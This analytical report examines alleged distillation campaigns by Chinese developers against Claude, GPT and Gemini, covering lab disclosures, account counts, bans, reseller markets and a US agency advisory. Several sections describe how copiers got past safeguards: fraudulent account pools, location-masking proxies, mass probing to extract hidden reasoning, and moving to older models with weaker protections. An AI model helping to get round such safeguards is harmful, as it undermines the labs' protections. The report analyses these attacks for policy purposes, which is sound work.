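| Identity check | A real company can pass | Each false account is harder to open |
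| Ownership check | Anthropic refuses the company; OpenAI and Google have no such rule | Works only if the lab discovers the real owner |
| Location block | No effect on staff in Singapore | Blocks direct use from China, but not through a reseller elsewhere |
| Usage limits | Apply, but large customers get high limits | Apply to each account, so the copier uses many |
| Classifiers | Apply | Apply |
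| Account linking | Adds little if there is only one account | Can expose the whole network |
| Hidden reasoning | Applies | Applies |
| Preserved thinking | Irrelevant, because Anthropic refuses the company | Applies, except to older accounts on some models |
| Altered answers | Possible once the lab is suspicious | Possible once the lab is suspicious |
| Shared indicators | Can warn other labs after a suspension | Can reveal the same network at several labs |

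OpenAI and Google have to rely mostly on classifiers and on hiding their models' reasoning when a company uses its own name. Account linking might still help if the company's staff also used undeclared accounts from the same network. A lab could monitor particular customers more closely or set lower limits for them, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have said that it does this for Chinese-owned customers.

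Knowing the customer does give the lab one advantage, because the lab can compare the customer's traffic with its business. Straits Parcel bought access for a chatbot that tracks deliveries, so 10,000 requests for university-level mathematics would look out of place. The comparison is less useful for Alibaba or Tencent, whose businesses are so varied that they could give an ordinary reason for almost any request.

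## What the labs' own records show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each disclosed attempts to copy their models. Anthropic's disclosures are the most detailed and cover the largest campaigns. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In every campaign where the labs describe the accounts used, the copiers hid their identities.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

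OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China on February 12. According to The News, OpenAI had seen users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its access restrictions, including third-party services that masked where requests came from. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. The published extracts include no count of accounts or exchanges, so they can't be used to estimate how much DeepSeek obtained.

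On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Computer Weekly quotes Google as saying the prompts were meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of task.

Anthropic published its first figures on February 23. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, while Moonshot also sought image recognition and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning and grades. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

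The accusation against Alibaba came in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee, shortly before a hearing on AI. A news report carried by Euronext puts the alleged activity at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that on September 10 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of trying to copy Claude. Anthropic's own report names seven and gives totals for five of them, including the phone maker Xiaomi and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad.

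| Developer | Published | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
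| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The September totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's increase was even larger. It averaged about 864,000 exchanges a day in July, and at that rate it sent more in five hours than Anthropic had attributed to it in the entire February report.

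Some of that growth may come from better detection, because Anthropic strengthened its classifiers between the February and September reports. The September totals also include kinds of traffic that the February report doesn't describe, such as requests that Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers typed.

OpenAI has published numbers for one campaign. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that activity was low on July 1 and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation. Alibaba sent Claude about as many prompts in eight minutes on its busiest day as the 16,000 OpenAI saw in those two days. However, the operators of the July campaign were after reasoning traces, which are more useful for copying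 a model than ordinary answers.

### How Anthropic's two Alibaba figures relate

Adding the June and September figures for Alibaba would count some exchanges twice, because both cover May 1 to June 5. The June letter's count starts nine days earlier, on April 22, and the September count runs through July 31. If Alibaba spread the letter's 28.8 million exchanges evenly over the 45 days it covers, about 5.8 million of them fell in April. The total from April 22 to July 31 would then be about 157 million.

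The September figure is surprisingly large if the June one was complete. In that case, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by June 5, which leaves at least 122 million for the next eight weeks. That is an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Alibaba would have more than tripled its daily rate of copying after Anthropic had discovered it and complained to the Senate.

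Alternatively, the June figure may have been far too low. Anthropic may have rechecked its records over the summer and found exchanges from May that it hadn't connected to Alibaba. It may also have counted more kinds of use, since the September report describes Alibaba employees using Claude to build infrastructure for training their own models, which isn't distillation.

Anthropic has not explained the difference, which reflects poorly on the safeguards in either case. If the June count was right, Anthropic knew about the campaign and still failed to stop it from growing. If the count was wrong, Anthropic's detection missed a large part of the biggest campaign it has measured, even while Anthropic was investigating that campaign.

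The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. The letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts. But in September Anthropic described two main pools, one with nearly 5,000 accounts, and said that Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts on the peak day. Turnover could explain the difference. If each of the 25,000 accounts had lasted a week before Anthropic closed it, only about 3,900 would have been open at any one time, close to the number used on the peak day.

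### How many requests each account sent

A lab that looks at accounts one by one needs to know how busy a distiller's account is. Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts and the number of days gives an average. For an operation in which Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, the calculation is

$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ requests}}{5{,}380 \text{ accounts} \times 10 \text{ days}} \approx 5.6$$

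The same calculation is possible for five other sets of figures.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | At most about 860 |
| Zhipu's processing of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
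| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| OpenAI's campaign, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that all of the requests in that row went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but doesn't state.

At the peak of Alibaba's activity, an account sent one request every 100 seconds, day and night. That is more than a person would type, but a programmer who leaves a coding agent running can produce several hundred requests a day, because the agent sends a new one at each step. Request volume alone therefore wouldn't distinguish Alibaba's accounts from those of busy software developers.

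Moonshot sent fewer than six requests a day per account, which is what an ordinary person might send, so its accounts would have passed almost any test of volume. The content was ordinary too, because the requests came from people who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. One was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic says Moonshot showed these customers Claude's answers without telling them and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

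A classifier that looks for repetitive prompts or grading requests would have found little in this traffic. The traffic was detectable instead through the connection between the accounts, which shared a reseller network.

Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic sells Claude. Anthropic attributes the accounts to a proxy network, which can make traffic from China appear to come from elsewhere, so their apparent location doesn't show that companies in Singapore took part. The case shows why a location rule achieves little by itself, since the requests looked to Anthropic like those of a few thousand light users in countries it supports.

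These averages assume that every account stayed open for the whole period. If Anthropic closed accounts along the way, the ones still open sent more requests per day than the table shows. For example, if each of Alibaba's accounts lasted a week, an open account would have sent about 165 requests a day rather than 26.

The averages are also weak evidence about an approved customer's usage, because such a customer has no need to spread its requests across accounts. On OpenAI's highest published usage tier for GPT-6 Astra, a single account could send as many requests in 200 minutes as Alibaba sent to Claude on its busiest day.

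### How the labs decide who is responsible

The technical data that Anthropic uses to link accounts also helps it identify the developers behind them, but the strength of this evidence varies. Anthropic says in its February report that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company, and that the technical data on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If that is correct, neither company could easily blame an unrelated reseller, though either could still say that its employees had acted on their own.

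Anthropic identified MiniMax from technical data and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. Matching dates alone are weaker evidence, because many developers release models at about the same time. Anthropic also noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A copier would do this, but many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

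In some cases Anthropic could see how developers used Claude's answers, because the developers also used Claude for the training work. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and help launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. This may be how Anthropic learned that Claude's reasoning had gone into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

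Such evidence is much closer to proof of distillation than a suspicious pattern of requests, but a copier can easily avoid leaving it. A developer that collected Claude's answers but used its own model to write its training software would reveal nothing about what it did with the answers.

Shared resellers make it harder to tell which developer an exchange came from. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts Alibaba used. A lab therefore has to divide a single account's traffic among several companies, and the totals in the table depend on how well Anthropic did this. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but it has not published the underlying data or a margin of error.

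Some of Anthropic's September claims are more tentative. It accuses MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations with Claude and GPT models, partly because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. It also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its own models to attract conversations that it could then put to Claude. The copying began in earnest as the trial was ending, but Anthropic says only that Xiaomi "may have" planned it that way.

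OpenAI has given less support for its accusation against Moonshot. It attributes only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, and says it can't tell whether all of the activity was related. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all 15,000 suspicious users to Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

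Anthropic accuses Moonshot of extracting reasoning traces by a similar method in the same months, which offers some corroboration. But the two labs share information about distillation, so their conclusions may not be fully independent.

### What happened after accounts were banned

Anthropic bans accounts when it finds a distillation campaign, but it wrote in February that a new account replaces each banned one. At the time, it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Two months later, according to Anthropic, Alibaba began a campaign that used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

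The clearest case of displacement is in the September report. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The ban may have interrupted the copying and cost Alibaba some money. Anthropic doesn't say when the ban happened, how long any interruption lasted or whether traffic fell afterwards, so the ban's effect can't be measured.

A case unrelated to distillation better shows how quickly a banned operator can return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relay networks it used. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-data-retention contracts, the kind of access that labs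 find hardest to investigate.

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity commentator, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the Alibaba campaign in July (Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The evidence on bans supports him, but bans can still be worthwhile if they make copying slower or more expensive. A developer that has to keep replacing thousands of accounts needs false identities, payment methods and staff time, and may lose access just when it needs data for a training run.

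OpenAI's response to the July campaign against it is more encouraging. OpenAI says it stopped the operation within about three days of the surge on July 24 and 25. In that time the number of suspicious users almost quadrupled, so a slower response would probably have let the operators obtain far more reasoning traces. But the activity had been going on at a low level for more than three weeks, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI noticed it at the time or found it later in its records. OpenAI also hasn't said how many traces the operators obtained, or whether they returned in August.

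### Reasoning traces and the move to less protected models

Anthropic describes an unnamed developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude's protections blocked the vast majority, but the developer then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

A low failure rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If only 1% of the attempts had succeeded, the developer would still have had 120 working methods, and it needed only one. Most security measures share this weakness, but a copier has an unusual advantage because it can test a method cheaply, learn the result at once and then repeat a working method hundreds of thousands of times.

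Before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking, Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered reasoning traces that it had encrypted. OpenAI fixed the flaw used in the July campaign against it and says other companies' models have the same weakness.

OpenAI has published internal test results in which attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. If those rates applied to every attempt by a real copier, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. However, OpenAI tested attacks it knew about, and the July operators succeeded with a method that the company called novel.

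The best evidence that a safeguard changed a copier's behaviour comes from Zhipu. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to improve the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws by copying that skill from Claude Fable. Anthropic says Fable's protections against cyber misuse degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the top model of another US lab, which Anthropic doesn't name. They chose those models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

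Fable's safeguards protected it in this case, but Zhipu still went ahead with its plan. It took its answers mainly from the other lab's model and used Opus 4.6 largely to grade them. Nobody outside the company can tell how much Zhipu lost by the change, because that depends on how much better Fable would have been as a teacher.

The case also concerns a narrow skill. The safeguards that stopped Zhipu exist to prevent cyberattacks and would not interfere with someone collecting Fable's answers on subjects such as accounting or web design. Still, the case suggests that copiers compare labs and choose the easiest target. A lab with weak protections could undermine the efforts of the others, and so could an old model that a lab still sells with fewer protections than its new ones.

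### What the counts leave out

The table includes only the copying campaigns that labs have detected, and nobody knows how many they have missed. The long list of Chinese developers that Anthropic has caught could mean that its detection is good, or that copying is so common that even mediocre detection finds a lot of it.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much training data a developer obtained. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot may not have kept every answer that it passed to its customers. SenseTime, by contrast, paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic would have seen those conversations as ordinary use at the time, and it gives no exchange total for SenseTime.

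The records have a more basic gap on Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign, which might not cover a subsidiary that quietly trained on answers it had bought under its own name. Anthropic also refuses such customers, so it should have no records of them. OpenAI and Google do serve them but have published far less. Apart from OpenAI's brief statement that it suspended users linked to Alibaba, neither has disclosed a case that might involve a customer it had knowingly approved.

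The labs' records don't rule out copying by approved customers, because an approved customer that copied a model would not show the signs that exposed most of the known campaigns, such as false identities and linked accounts.

The labs have an interest in how the public sees these figures. Anthropic, which wants the government's help against Chinese competitors, sent its letter about Alibaba to senators who were about to hold a hearing. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. High figures strengthen the case for new controls. They also support Anthropic's argument in February that Chinese labs' rapid progress is not a sign that chip controls have failed.

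But large numbers can also embarrass Anthropic, because they show that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks. They may also lead investors to ask how long it can stay ahead of rivals that learn from its models. Anthropic reported other unflattering details, such as the second pool of accounts and the traces that copiers managed to extract. This makes it less likely that it invented the campaigns, though it doesn't settle whether the totals are accurate. An outside auditor with access to the account records could check the totals without making customer data public, but no lab appears to have arranged this.

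### How the accused companies have responded

The accused developers have said little. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's February memo. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter and had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the paper published its article. None of the seven developers appears to have publicly answered the September report.

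In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, called Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's progress. He argued that distillation is a common way to make models smaller, which is true but doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used false accounts to distil a model whose owner had refused to serve it. Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

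China's commerce ministry also rejected the US agencies' claims as groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry rejected them on September 9, the day before Anthropic's report came out.

When US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude to make its Kimi K3 model, several experts replied that there was no proof, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report partly addresses this objection by describing how Moonshot gathered Claude's reasoning traces for training, but it doesn't link those traces to K3 or estimate how much they improved any Kimi model.

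## What US agencies, reporters and researchers found

Outsiders can't inspect the labs' account records, so they have looked for evidence of distillation elsewhere. Three US agencies published an advisory in September 2026, Reuters reviewed Chinese research papers and patents, and several writers have studied the resale of access to US models. In late November, people close to two Chinese developers told Reuters that the labs' new safeguards were slowing those companies.

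### The agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of industrial-scale distillation. WaterISAC relayed the warning to US water utilities in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Two days later, Anthropic published a count of about 190 million exchanges with Claude alone, which is consistent with the agencies' "millions". Anthropic has published no total for StepFun, so the agencies must have had information beyond Anthropic's public figures.

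The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, not a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show how much distillation contributed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens copied from US models would be less than 0.1% of the total. Those tokens could still be important, because a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches the model to reason and follow instructions. To support their claim, the agencies would need to know how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, which is hard for anyone outside the companies to find out.

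The performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 complicates the agencies' account. The Information reports that K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of both GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenges the idea that Chinese labs are "just distilling American intelligence". A model trained only to imitate other models would struggle to outperform them. However, a developer can distill several models to combine their strengths, then improve the result with reinforcement learning, so the ranking doesn't rule out heavy distillation.

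The agencies recommend that US labs watch for unusual usage, give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, and exchange information with cloud providers and resellers. None of these measures depends on who owns the customer, so OpenAI and Google could adopt all three and keep selling to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled GPT-5 and several Claude models to improve its own models at coding, customer service and other tasks. If so, Alibaba was copying OpenAI's models months before OpenAI suspended the Alibaba-linked users in June 2026. But the agencies don't say which accounts were used, so the copying could have come from false accounts, resellers or the Singapore subsidiary.

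### The advisory's dates

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists a dozen US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later released updates under the same names, so for nine of the listed models, the table compares the model's release date with the date of the first DeepSeek update that followed it.

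| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of V3 or R1 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | V3-0324, March 24, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 17, 2025 | R1-0528, May 28, 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1-0528, May 28, 2025 | 6 days |
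| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 | 16 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 1, 2025 | 9 weeks |

The updates explain how a model such as Claude 3.7 could have helped to train "V3", but the agencies' dates still can't be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so DeepSeek couldn't have finished copying it by the middle of that year. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also came out too late. The agencies most likely merged lists from different periods or gave the wrong end date. DeepSeek may well have copied all of these models, but over a longer period and for later versions of its own models than the advisory implies.

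The list also gives little support to the claim about the original R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to train R1, and neither was built to write out long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024, isn't on the list. The agencies name a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names. The agencies presumably mean GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1.

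For Moonshot, the agencies list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for free in August 2025. Its licence lets anyone copy the model and doesn't forbid training on its output, so distilling it isn't an attack on anything proprietary.

Moonshot could have used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the agencies claim, but it had little time to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, switched it off on June 12 because of the export order, and could restore it only after June 30. K3 was public by July 23. Moonshot therefore had less than five weeks of general access to Fable 5 to collect answers, train on them and release K3. *Moonshot, Revisited*, a newsletter article, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found signs of data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. His result supports the general accusation against Moonshot but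 casts doubt on the agencies' claim about Fable 5. It doesn't prove that Moonshot never used Fable 5, because such a test can miss data that left no recognisable trace.

The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, but DeepSeek presented the figure as the cost of the final training run, excluding earlier research. Buying copied data would have added little to it, since a billion output tokens cost $10,000 at OpenAI's GPT-4o price of $10 per million. The large hidden cost is what US labs spent to build the teacher models.

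These errors don't show that the six companies are innocent. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate accusations against several of them, with more precise dates. But the advisory's details need checking, and it can't be treated as independent confirmation of everything the labs say.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. A spokesperson called distillation "essentially a neutral technical approach" that developers around the world use, including American ones, Chen and Li report. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Both ministries responded shortly before planned talks between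 the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The agencies had already conceded that the technique is legitimate, and the ministry's reply doesn't address the false accounts, masked locations or breaches of contract.

The charge of a double standard goes back to July, when China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). This is very likely true, but the comparison is weak because the leading Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation.

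Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. It made no concrete commitments. US courts haven't decided whether distillation is such theft, so the offer may not have meant much.

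### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

On November 17, 2026, Reuters published findings from over 300 documents it had collected from China, including research papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government publications. This evidence doesn't depend on any US lab or agency. Reuters concluded that training on the output of US models had grown from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers used US models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, and companies then built software to automate the work and hired specialists to prepare the data.

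AsiaOne's version of the story gives three examples from research papers:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-72B, further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the results before training smaller Qwen models on them.
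- In February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, in order to train a smaller model to do the same.

The Alibaba paper is especially useful because it comes from the accused company. In it, Alibaba's researchers described how they trained Qwen models on GPT's output, a step that OpenAI can't see from its own records. The paper doesn't prove that Alibaba ran the campaigns against Claude, which came later and targeted other skills.

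The first example also shows how little traffic a distillation project can need. Five thousand answers is a thirtieth the size of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report. A single account could have collected them in a month at about 170 a day. That is ordinary use for a small business, so a usage limit would not have stopped it.

The papers and patents Reuters reviewed are likely to leave out the most valuable or most embarrassing work, because companies publish research that they don't mind others seeing. Reuters selected the 300 documents, so they can't show what share of Chinese developers use distillation. A published paper is good evidence of distillation but weak evidence of deception. The three examples don't establish how the researchers reached the US models. OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China since July 2024, but some Chinese organisations had lawful access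 through other companies, as ByteDance said it did through Microsoft.

The Chinese government documents partly qualify what the US agencies say about Beijing. In them, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, particularly in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Since Beijing promotes the technique, it presumably knows that some companies apply it to US models. That is consistent with the agencies' phrase about "awareness", but does not show that Beijing directed those companies to do so.

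People Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers had warned in their paper that developers who rely too much on distillation may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

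### The SCSP report

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington technology and national security think tank, published a report on Chinese distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a web companion to the report, gives its headline figures of at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the sum of Anthropic's February and June figures, not new evidence, and SCSP labels them as the provider's allegations. Anthropic's September figures had already made the total far too low when the report came out.

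SCSP compares the best US and Chinese models over time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP read approximate values from the index's chart and found a US lead of 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a US lead of 5 points.

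SCSP warns that these scores can't show how much of China's progress came from its own engineering and how much from distillation. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that distillation campaigns closed the gap. Chinese models narrowed it by about 23 points before February 2025, and most of that period came before late 2024, when the campaigns in the agencies' advisory begin. The gap widened again during most of 2025, while DeepSeek and others were supposedly copying the newest US models.

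The same numbers can be read in other ways. Chinese developers may have been distilling US models well before anyone tracked it, as ByteDance did in 2023. Without distillation, the gap might also have widened further in 2025. And a developer can use a teacher model to prepare its own model for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks, in which case the scores would overstate the student model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a similar point in April when he accused foreign companies of releasing copied models that only appear to match American ones (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

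SCSP also traces where Chinese models are used. It finds documented government use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties between the Chinese state and MiniMax or Moonshot. The security argument for stopping distillation is weaker if a copied model is used only in something like a shopping app.

### The resale market

A Chinese developer can buy access to US models from people who already run thousands of false accounts. Zilan Qian described this market for *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and Uren summarises her account. Separate businesses supply accounts, identities and payment services, while transfer stations pass customers' requests to the US models. Most of the demand comes from people with no interest in copying a model, such as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. They use this market because the labs won't sell to them directly.

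Access is also cheap. Uren reports that resellers charge 70% to 90% less than official prices. At the lengths assumed earlier, a million exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $68,000 from Anthropic and between $6,800 and $20,400 from a reseller. Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit free credits and share subscriptions among customers. Some cheat customers by charging for a leading model and answering with a cheaper one.

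Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the market's total size. The best indication comes from Anthropic's records, which include one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That figure is a minimum for one lab, and it doesn't show how many customers used each account. A large market also doesn't mean an equally large amount of distillation because, as SCSP points out, a transfer station's customers aren't necessarily all copying models.

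Some resellers also keep their customers' requests and the model's answers and sell these records to developers as training data. The customers have already paid for the answers, so the records cost the reseller almost nothing, and it can sell the same ones to several developers. The lab has no distillation campaign to detect, because the requests come from people who aren't trying to train a model, such as a student who wants help with an essay or a programmer fixing a bug. SenseTime's purchases of other people's conversations with Claude show that at least one large developer has used such data.

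Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct campaigns. Some of the trade is public. *Moonshot, Revisited* reports that people offer collections of answers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and advertise them as coming from Fable 5 and meant for distillation.

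Bought records are less useful for training than answers a copier collects itself. The buyer can't choose the questions, so it gets many emails and school essays and perhaps very little advanced mathematics. If the reseller substituted a cheaper model, the buyer may be training on answers from a model it could have downloaded for free. The records also usually lack the full reasoning trace, because they contain only what customers could see.

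### Why the market weakens location and ownership rules

A location rule does little to stop resellers, because they can make requests from China appear to come from a supported country. The Moonshot accounts, for example, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

An ownership rule applies to the registered customer, who may be a person in a supported country with no Chinese employer or investor who has lent or sold their identity. Anthropic could verify that person's documents and still not learn who was asking the questions. Ownership checks are even less likely to identify who buys records of the conversations afterwards. A programmer in Amsterdam who uses a cheap reseller could unknowingly supply training data to a developer in Beijing, even though nobody in the conversation was Chinese or in China.

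The reseller market also undermines OpenAI's approach. Suppose the parent of Straits Parcel, the imaginary Singapore subsidiary, wanted GPT's answers to train its own model. It could buy them from a reseller and use the subsidiary's account only to track deliveries. OpenAI might monitor that account closely for years and find nothing wrong, because the copying would happen through accounts it had never connected with the company.

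Refusing to serve the subsidiary therefore wouldn't cut its parent off from the data, but an ownership rule still makes ordinary use harder. A Chinese-owned bank or carmaker can't safely send confidential documents through a reseller that might sell them, and it can't build a product on a service that may disappear when a lab bans the accounts. Anthropic's rule will probably do more to keep Chinese-owned companies from using Claude in their businesses than to stop developers from training on Claude's answers.

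### Whether the US can beat this market

Uren argues that distillation is a by-product of a market that would exist anyway, because ordinary Chinese users want American models and will pay for them. He thinks action against distillers alone would leave that demand in place, and resellers would keep producing records that developers can buy. He expects the market to adapt to anything short of a total ban. He writes that the June export order on Anthropic's models probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because it stopped almost everyone from using the models.

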